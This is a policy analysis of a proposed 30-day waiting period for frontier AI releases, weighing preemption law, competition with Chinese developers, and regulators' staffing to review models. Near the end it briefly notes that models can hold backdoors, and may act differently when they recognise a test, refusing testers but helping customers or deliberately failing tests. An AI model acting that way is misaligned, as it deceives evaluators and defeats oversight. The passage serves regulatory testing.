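The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act is narrower but leaves less room for this kind of argument. It bars states from requiring developers to disclose test results "to any State", so California could not demand the notice. It also bars them from requiring approval as a condition of release, which rules out a licence. California probably couldn't get around these limits by starting a 30-day waiting period when the developer publishes the report that federal law requires, even if it argued that it was asking for no new information and no approval. The bill lets states regulate deployers only if they put no substantive duties on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release".

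Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill might leave in place many generally applicable laws on consumer protection and transparency, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. A waiting period that applied only to frontier developers would be hard to classify as generally applicable.

More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, objected to losing their powers and asked Congress in June to drop preemption from the Obernolte–Trahan plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force.

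A 30-day wait seems more protective than a duty to publish, but a developer could dispute that. If its model finds software flaws, the developer could argue that delaying release leaves hospitals and power companies exposed for another month. Unless Congress explains how to compare a delay with other protections, courts would have to decide case by case.

### Lawsuits so far

No company or federal agency appears to have sued over the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws by early December 2026, so no court has applied *Ross* to any of them. Two of the three laws had not taken effect by then, and California's requires companies to do things many of them already did.

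The main case so far concerned Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit, claiming that the law itself required discrimination and so violated the Equal Protection Clause (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). The department's intervention was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Colorado replaced the law in May, before a court had ruled on xAI's or the department's claims.

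Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that in August the department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. Neither case involves a rule about catastrophic risk or release timing.

A state's courts could also delay new models. In November 2026, advocacy groups sued leading AI companies under California law, asking for a freeze on new models (Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026)). If they won, a judge would impose the freeze on particular companies for breaking existing law. Unlike a waiting period, it would have no fixed length and would not begin with a filing.

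### Did legal risk keep a waiting period out?

Governors and legislators in the three states don't appear to have publicly cited the dormant commerce clause or preemption as a reason for weakening their frontier AI laws. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on policy grounds, and later cuts to the California and New York bills followed industry opposition and negotiations with a governor. Fear of a lawsuit can't have removed a waiting period from these bills, because even the stronger versions didn't have one.

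The timing also counts against a legal explanation. Newsom signed SB 53 after the Senate rejected the moratorium and before Trump created the task force. Governor Hochul signed New York's act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois followed the next summer. CSIS found that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Copying California has a legal advantage, because matching duties burden interstate companies less, but it was also the easiest deal to reach with the industry.

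Legislators might still have worried about lawsuits without saying so, since a sponsor gains nothing by advertising a bill's legal weaknesses. Colorado is the best evidence that a suit can add pressure, although its legislators were already trying to amend their law when xAI sued. MultiState reported that Trump's threat to withhold broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills in 2026. A state can lose that money even if no court rules its law invalid.

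## Would a waiting period slow innovation or lose a race?

Opponents of waiting periods for AI models have mostly argued about speed rather than law. In May 2026, the White House was considering the 90-day review it later dropped. The Next Web reported that AI companies objected that compulsory testing would slow American innovation, help Chinese firms that had no such duty, and set a precedent for government gatekeeping.

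### The case against waiting

A waiting period keeps a useful product from people who want it, and those who defend computer networks may lose the most. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, a sign that AI is finding such flaws at scale. If the next model could find a flaw in a bank's software, a 30-day wait would give attackers another month to find it before the bank does.

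A waiting period would delay American developers but not their rivals abroad. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 at prices well below those of competing American models. Customers waiting for a new American model might try K3, and some would stay with it. K3 is also an open-weight model, so no later law can recall copies already downloaded.

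Opponents also worry that start-ups would find the rules harder to afford, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over many products, while a start-up may have only one. Another concern is that a waiting period might gradually turn into a licensing requirement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, already calls the White House's voluntary review a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

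### What a month is worth

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that rate, a 30-day wait is worth

14 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.2 points.

In Epoch's data from September 1, 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 162.5 points, and Kimi K3 was the highest-scoring Chinese model with 157.3. The last column compares each wait with the gap between the two models.

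| Wait | Example | Index points | Share of the gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | GPT-5.6's limited release | 0.5 | 10% |
| 21 days | Warner's bill | 0.8 | 16% |
| 30 days | US merger law | 1.2 | 22% |
| 90 days | The abandoned draft order | 3.5 | 67% |

A month of progress is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Fable 5, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. A three-month delay is a much more serious concern, because it would use up two thirds of the American lead in this comparison.

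The leading American companies are closer to each other. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 164. That two-point lead is about 52 days of progress, so a 30-day wait for OpenAI alone would have used up more than half of it. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new model took the top score every 53 days on average.

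#### What the sum leaves out

The best score may have risen faster since Epoch drew its trend line. The line predicted about 169 points in early December 2026, but the best score had reached 174 by then, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data. If the score kept rising as fast as it has since June, it would gain about two points in 30 days and nearly six in 90. Some of the rise since June may come from Epoch revising its scores, as it did when it raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 161 to 162.

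Index points also don't translate directly into useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A user might not notice one extra point, or might find that it makes the model good enough for a particular job.

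Then there is the money. Take a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue whose new model would raise sales by 10 percent. A 30-day wait costs it about

$20 billion × 0.10 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $164 million.

Customers would keep paying for the old model, so the developer would lose only the extra revenue from the new one. A start-up with no older model to sell would lose all of its income for the month.

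The most important omission is what happens over several releases. If a developer keeps training its next model during each wait, every release comes out 30 days late and the loss stays at 1.2 points. If each wait also holds up the next model, the delays add up. A developer that used to improve its best model every 122 days would now take 152, and its progress would slow to

14 × 122 ÷ 152 ≈ 11.2 points a year.

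After two years it would be about 5.5 points lower than it would otherwise have been, slightly more than the gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

Developers also release models often. Epoch lists seven that Anthropic released between February 5 and July 24, 2026. A waiting period for each would have kept at least one on hold for most of that time, which is a good reason to require one only for releases that bring new dangers.

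### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Estimates of the American lead over Chinese models run from weeks to eight months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

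Kimi K3 reopened the argument three months later. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap was now a matter of weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the gap at four months or more, with a best guess of six.

They disagree partly because they trust different tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But when British and American government testers ran their own cyber tests, K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). The government result matters more for a waiting period, since hacking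 is one of the dangers it would be meant to catch.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining gap at 2.7 percent. That percentage is hard to convert into months. The Stanford report says AI is outpacing the tests. When a test becomes too easy, a weaker model can score almost as well as a stronger one.

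Even within Epoch AI's figures, the estimated lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the method. Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap equals nearly seven months.

If Chinese companies are six months behind, a 30-day wait gives up a sixth of that lead. That loss seems tolerable if the wait catches a severe danger. A 90-day wait gives up half the lead. If Fedasiuk is right, even 30 days could let a Chinese company release a comparable model first.

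A waiting period might also slow rivals that train on the delayed model's answers, a practice called distillation. *On Kimi K3* describes Moonshot's K3 as partly distilled from Claude, and Moonshot can't collect a new model's answers until it has access to that model. But the article also says distillation is nowhere near the whole explanation for K3, so a wait would delay only part of a rival's progress.

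### What developers can do while they wait

Research can continue during a wait before public release, because staff can still use the model, train it further and start on its successor. If the race is about which country has the most capable AI, rather than which company sells it first, the United States loses little by waiting.

That reply is much weaker if the wait covers internal use, because developers now use their models to build better ones. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

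An internal hold still wouldn't bring research to a stop, because staff would keep the previous model. Suppose the new one lets them work 20 percent faster. Holding it for 30 days costs

30 × 0.20 = 6 days of work at the old pace.

If the new model doubled their speed, the wait would set them back 30 days. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between such figures. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to interpret it.

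The voluntary US framework may already restrict internal use. According to Nolan, who cites Axios, developers must keep a model in a high-security environment during the review and limit employees' access to it. A developer could lose more research time this way than under a compulsory wait that applied only to public release.

Some leaders of these companies would welcome slower research, at least under certain conditions. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that each developer commit not to cross set capability limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. For them, slower research could be a benefit of a hold on internal use.

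Anthropic sped up while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated. This is weak evidence that a company won't slow down alone, and a reason to prefer one rule for all developers.

#### Does a common rule keep rivals in order?

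If two American companies each wait 30 days, whichever was ahead stays ahead, but the order can change if only one has to wait. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public 30 days later, on July 9. A 30-day wait that applied only to Anthropic would have erased its head start.

A waiting period that applies to all developers could still delay one company and not its rival. This could happen if one company's model scored just above the danger threshold and its rival's just below, or if officials paused the countdown for one company while they asked it a question. The rule also wouldn't delay a foreign developer that sells only in other countries.

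#### What voluntary holds and recalls suggest

Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software. The model was seven months ahead of past trends in writing exploit code, according to an Epoch review that againstmoloch relays in *AI Radar #31*. A company with that kind of lead has time to hold a model back, but a company one point ahead of its nearest rival might not do the same.

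Supporters of a wait argue that testing first is less disruptive than a recall. Export controls took Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, so a 30-day wait would have kept it from users for longer than the recall did, even if the wait had prevented the recall. But a recall also disrupts businesses that have already built on the model, as it did Legion LegalTech, and comparing days leaves out the harm a dangerous model might do. The case for testing first therefore has to rest on preventing severe harm. Fable 5 is poor evidence for that case, since weeks of government testing hadn't prevented the controls.

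### Evidence from medicines, devices and mergers

Economists have measured the effects of regulatory delay most thoroughly for medicines. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster approvals saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

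This is good evidence that delay can do more harm than mistakes. But those drugs needed full approval, which took far longer than 30 days. A drug also mostly endangers the people who take it, while a model can help someone attack thousands of people who never used it. And a company can stop selling a drug, but a developer can't withdraw weights it has published.

Deadlines also had a drawback. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found more safety withdrawals among drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline than among those it approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, a fixed waiting period might have some of the same effect on officials reviewing an AI model.

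Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017) deals more directly with new technology. The first medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than the devices that followed it. The technology's novelty explained little of the difference, but reviews were considerably shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines. Small firms were also less likely to be first. An AI law with a published danger threshold should therefore cause less delay than one that leaves companies unsure where the threshold is, and small developers would probably benefit most.

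Merger law offers evidence on the other side. In 2001 Congress exempted many smaller deals from the duty to notify and wait. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that mergers between competitors then became more common among the newly exempt deals. Some companies had evidently avoided such mergers because officials would see them first. An AI developer might likewise fix a problem before filing. But the study measures the combined effect of notice and waiting, so it can't show how much the wait contributed, and it doesn't estimate the burden of waiting on harmless deals.

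Researchers could study these laws because agencies had handled thousands of cases. For AI, researchers have only a few cases, such as GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, and none involved a waiting period required by law.

Securities registration and the GPT-5.6 release both support Thierer's concern that a waiting period can turn into a licence. An automatic end date helps only if a developer believes it can release the model once the period ends without angering the regulator. Congress could strengthen that belief by barring officials from treating a release after the deadline as a reason for later action against the developer.

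### Who gains from a review?

A waiting period limited to frontier models would not apply to most small developers. For the developers it covers, the paperwork would probably be modest, judging by the Commerce Department's estimate for its 2024 reporting rule. The month of delay matters more than the paperwork, and it would hurt a young company most.

The unpublished White House framework has given large companies a different advantage. Nolan reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the August meeting where officials presented it. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. Companies at the meeting could start preparing for a review while their smaller competitors didn't know what it involved. Stan (2026), in *The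 rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, called the secrecy an advantage for incumbents.

More than two dozen organizations made the same complaint to Trump on September 9. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they warned that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry controls its regulator. The signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and Thierer's own R Street Institute, as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. Another group, Protect Democracy, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework.

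The letter objects to secrecy rather than delay. A public statute would remove most of the advantage that secrecy creates, because every developer could read the tests and deadlines.

Open-weight developers may have gained from the framework, which appears to exclude their models. Companies trying to catch up, including the Chinese companies that worry Washington most, would then face fewer obstacles. Nolan found that some developers instead fear open-weight models will be at a disadvantage, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". It is too early to tell which effect is stronger.

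### What if anyone can already download something similar?

According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Open-weight models are further behind on longer hacking tasks.

Those months are roughly how long defenders have with a closed model before attackers can download something comparable. If nobody can use the closed model during a 30-day wait, defenders lose between a seventh and a quarter of that time. If selected defenders get it on the first day, they lose very little. Giving selected defenders early access is therefore probably the most useful change a legislature could make to a simple waiting period.

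A wait makes little sense for a model that is no more dangerous than one already available for download. Holding it back would delay its developer by a month without keeping its abilities from anyone. A law could exempt such models by comparing their test results with those of the best downloadable model. The exemption would cover more releases as open models caught up with the frontier, and nearly all releases if open models matched it.

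The comparison would have to be about specific dangers. K3 was close to the leading American models on general benchmarks but well behind them on the government's cyber tests, so a new American model could be only slightly better than K3 overall and still much better at breaking into networks.

Foreign developers sometimes leave time for testing anyway. Moonshot offered K3 as a service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The 11-day gap gave British and American testers time to complete a preliminary cyber assessment, but neither government had the power to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights.

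American developers have commercial reasons to want limits on open weights. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that their chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they saw a serious competitive threat. A legislature that requires a longer wait for open weights because nobody can recall them would also help companies that sell closed models. It should check that the longer wait applies only to dangers that current open models don't already pose.

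## Could a regulator review a notice in the time allowed?

If an authority received 40 notices a year and had 30 days for each, about ten specialists could read every file and test the ten most worrying models. Testing all 40 would take about 26 people on average, and nearly 50 in the busiest weeks. These estimates are rough, but the number of models officials try to test matters more than the length of the wait.

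### Who would read the notice?

In Washington the obvious reviewer is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. (By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) Congress allocated it $10 million, according to an April letter from House members that ARI (2026) published, and a federal technology fund lent it another $10 million across two years. The think tank IFP therefore puts its funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million. IFP also estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so the money would pay for at most

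$15 million ÷ $350,000 ≈ 43 people,

with nothing left for computing.

CAISI has little say over what happens to its findings. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 model days before the government forced the model offline, but the tests had little influence on that decision. In June the administration also ordered the center to stop publishing its assessments. Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports of that order.

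By November, CAISI still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior officials there.

The National Security Agency decides which models Trump's June 2026 order covers, but it doesn't publish how many people it has for the job. The order relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service warned that the order's review period might be too short to identify the risks.

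The EU's AI Office has more staff, though many work on other parts of the AI Act. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 EU budget (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*).

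In 2025 that unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the office had since appointed an Oxford computer scientist as adviser and could call on a panel of 60 independent experts. But the safety and compliance teams together have 72 people, and a report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

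Britain's AI Security Institute has the most resources of any of these bodies. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. According to Transformer, it has almost six times as much funding as CAISI and more than three times as many staff.

American states have barely begun to hire staff. California's governor proposed two posts at the Office of Emergency Services to set up channels for incident reports and confidential risk summaries, not to test models. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) also lists eight posts for the state's Department of Justice.

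New York's oversight office, DIGIT, got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). A new unit under the state's Attorney General will lead enforcement (PYMNTS, *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*, 2026). The unit was still hiring in mid-November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

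| Body | Staff | Money per year | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Enough money for about 43 technical staff | About $15 million | IFP, fiscal 2026 |
| EU AI Office | 145, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in compliance | Part of the Commission's budget | Soares, July 30, 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million | AI Security Institute, undated |
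| California Office of Emergency Services | Two posts for SB 53 | $618,000 | California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, proposal as of March 5, 2026 |
| New York's DIGIT | One full-time hire | Paid by large developers | Spangler, September 21, 2026; EconoTimes, November 18, 2026 |

### How many notices would arrive?

Past releases give a rough idea of how many notices a regulator would receive. In Epoch AI's data, a new model took the top score every 53 days on average between September 2024 and June 2026. If only record-setting models needed a notice, there would be about seven notices a year. But Anthropic alone released seven models between February 5 and July 24, 2026, which is one every 28 days, or 13 a year. If all five companies with CAISI testing agreements kept that pace and every release needed a notice, there would be 65 a year. Forty is a reasonable working figure between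 the two.

To find the average number under review, multiply the notices per year by the days each review takes and divide by 365:

40 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.3 models at once.

Agencies rarely publish the size of their testing teams, so suppose each model needs eight testers for the full 30 days, with three on hacking, three on biological and chemical weapons, and two on safeguards.

| Which releases need a notice | Notices a year | Under review at once | Testers needed |
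|---|---|---|---|
| Only models that set a record | 7 | 0.6 | 5 |
| The working figure | 40 | 3.3 | 26 |
| Every release by five companies at Anthropic's pace | 65 | 5.3 | 43 |
| The working figure, plus two minor updates to each model | 120 | 9.9 | 79 |

Reviews may take longer than 30 days. Officials had GPT-5.6 for about six weeks before its public release. If each review took 43 days, 40 notices a year would keep an average of 4.7 models under review at once and occupy 38 testers, the AI Office's entire safety unit.

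Averages also understate the staff needed in busy periods. If notices arrived at random, six or more models would be under review about 12 percent of the time, or roughly six weeks a year. Six models need 48 testers. Developers who time their launches against each other would make the bunching worse.

At IFP's rate, 26 testers would cost about $9.2 million a year. With IFP's allowances for other overheads, contractors and computing, the total would be about $12 million. That is four fifths of CAISI's current budget, so the center would have to drop most of its other work.

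A longer waiting period doesn't necessarily raise that cost. Eight people working for 30 days do 240 person-days of work. To do the same work on one model, the authority would need 17 people if it had 14 days and three if it had 90.

### What can officials find in that time?

Officials can review a notice by reading the developer's file, testing the model themselves, or both. Officials who read the file can spot a missing test, a result that contradicts the developer's safety framework, or a safeguard that nobody tried to break. But the file won't cover an ability the developer never looked for.

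Testing a model takes longer than running a set of questions and adding up the score. IFP explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on the tools and instructions it is given, so evaluators have to experiment to find the best setup. They must then read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

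Few real reviews have public dates. British and American testers had at most 11 days for their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which covered only its cyber abilities. They had weeks to test Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers found the bypass.

A review depends on the skill and number of the testers as well as the time allowed. According to Transformer, the developers' own safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

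From these few cases, a review might achieve roughly this much:

| Time | By reading the file | By testing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Gaps and contradictions | Results from ready-made tests, and a first look at one danger |
| 30 days | Answers to one round of questions | Several dangers, and attempts to break the safeguards |
| 90 days | A check of the developer's methods by outside experts | Long hacking tasks, and new tests after the developer fixes a problem |

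Even with 90 days, a regulator would leave some dangers unexamined. For example, a model might contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior, and IFP describes testing for backdoors as an open research problem.

### How a review can go wrong

If a release goes ahead because officials ran out of time, customers could easily mistake this approval by lapse for a finding that the model is safe.

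A government shutdown would make lapses very likely. The one in late 2025 lasted 43 days, so a 30-day review period that started on its first day would have expired before most staff came back. A law could pause the review period during shutdowns, but then a budget dispute in Congress would delay every new model. Whichever rule Congress chose, the authority should publish whether anyone read each file and whether anyone tested the model. CAISI couldn't do that under the present bar on publishing its assessments.

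Officials who are short of time can also stop the clock by asking questions. If every review included a 10-day pause, the average number of reviews open at once would rise from 3.3 to 4.4. A cap on pauses would limit the delay but make lapses more likely if the authority is understaffed.

An authority with few testers will rely on the developer's own results, which can understate what a model can do even when the developer reports them honestly. In July 2026 the British institute warned that developers and policymakers risk underestimating a model if they use cheap tests, and said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

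A notice should therefore state how much computing the developer spent on each test, and officials should repeat the most important tests with a larger computing budget. IFP allows only about 8 percent as much for computing as for staff, which may not be enough to repeat those tests.

Finally, **a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test**. It might refuse a tester's dangerous request but answer the same request from a customer, or deliberately fail a test of something it can do. Running the same tests for longer wouldn't solve this, but testers can make their tests resemble ordinary use, try a version of the model without safeguards, or examine the model's internal workings.

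Reviewing a notice in the time allowed requires more access than a customer gets. The European Commission's evaluators can already demand that access. They can also have logging turned off, which would make it harder for a developer to train its next model on their tests.

### What would make the workload manageable?

**Sorting by risk** would save the most work, as it does for the merger agencies, which send second requests in only about 2 percent of deals. Suppose two people spend 14 days reading each of the 40 files, and teams of eight then test ten models for 30 days each. The authority would need about

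(40 × 14 ÷ 365 × 2) + (10 × 30 ÷ 365 × 8) ≈ 3 + 7 = 10 people.

Their salaries would cost about $3.5 million, which CAISI could afford. But to keep the review within the 30 days, the testers might have to start before the readers had finished. A developer's weak tests could also make a dangerous model look harmless to the readers, so officials should test a few of the apparently safe models, chosen at random.

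**Fees** could pay for a larger staff. New York already makes large developers pay for their own oversight. The $12 million cost of testing every model comes to $300,000 per notice if spread over 40 notices. That is less than 0.2% of the $164 million that a 30-day wait cost a developer with $20 billion in revenue in the earlier example. Such a developer might pay more if the money shortened the wait. The $84 million that IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI needs would come to $2.1 million per notice.

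Congress and the White House have agreed for some time that CAISI needs more money. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration has asked for only $27 million for fiscal 2027, and a House budget rule capped a bill to fund the center at $20 million. Fees would avoid these limits only if Congress let the authority spend them without a new appropriation each year.

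**Outside evaluators** could add skilled people faster than a government can hire them. Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license independent organizations to audit models. For a 30-day review, the authority would need contracts and security clearances in place before the notice arrived, and it should choose the evaluator itself so that the developer can't pick a lenient one. Giving models to more organizations also creates more places where they could be stolen. The Congressional Research Service worries that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems will attract attackers.

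Automated tests would free people for work that needs judgment. IFP expects the tests to run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic, given how quickly other tests have become too easy for new models. The authority could at least build and update its tests before the review period starts, because a notice triggered by training compute can arrive months before release.

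### Should the staff come before the law?

Supporters of a waiting period can reply that governments hire reviewers once a law gives them something to review, so a small staff today is no reason to reject the law. Some evidence supports this. The AI Office started in 2024, the year the AI Act became law, and had 145 people two years later. California proposed its new posts to carry out SB 53.

But regulators may get staff late, or not at all. New York's office got its first full-time employee nine months after the governor signed the RAISE Act and about three months before enforcement was due to begin. The European Commission gained its power to fine developers in August 2026, while the 38 extra posts still depended on the next year's budget. Trump's order gave federal agencies new tasks but no extra funding. Britain built a larger testing body than CAISI without any law requiring developers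 to submit their models.

A shortage of staff is therefore a good reason to delay the start of the waiting period, but a weak reason not to pass a law. Congress could require notices immediately and begin the 30-day wait once the authority had hired, say, ten qualified reviewers. It would need to set a latest start date, or an administration that disliked the law could block the wait by not hiring anyone. If that date came and the authority still had no reviewers, every developer would lose a month and officials would learn nothing about the models.
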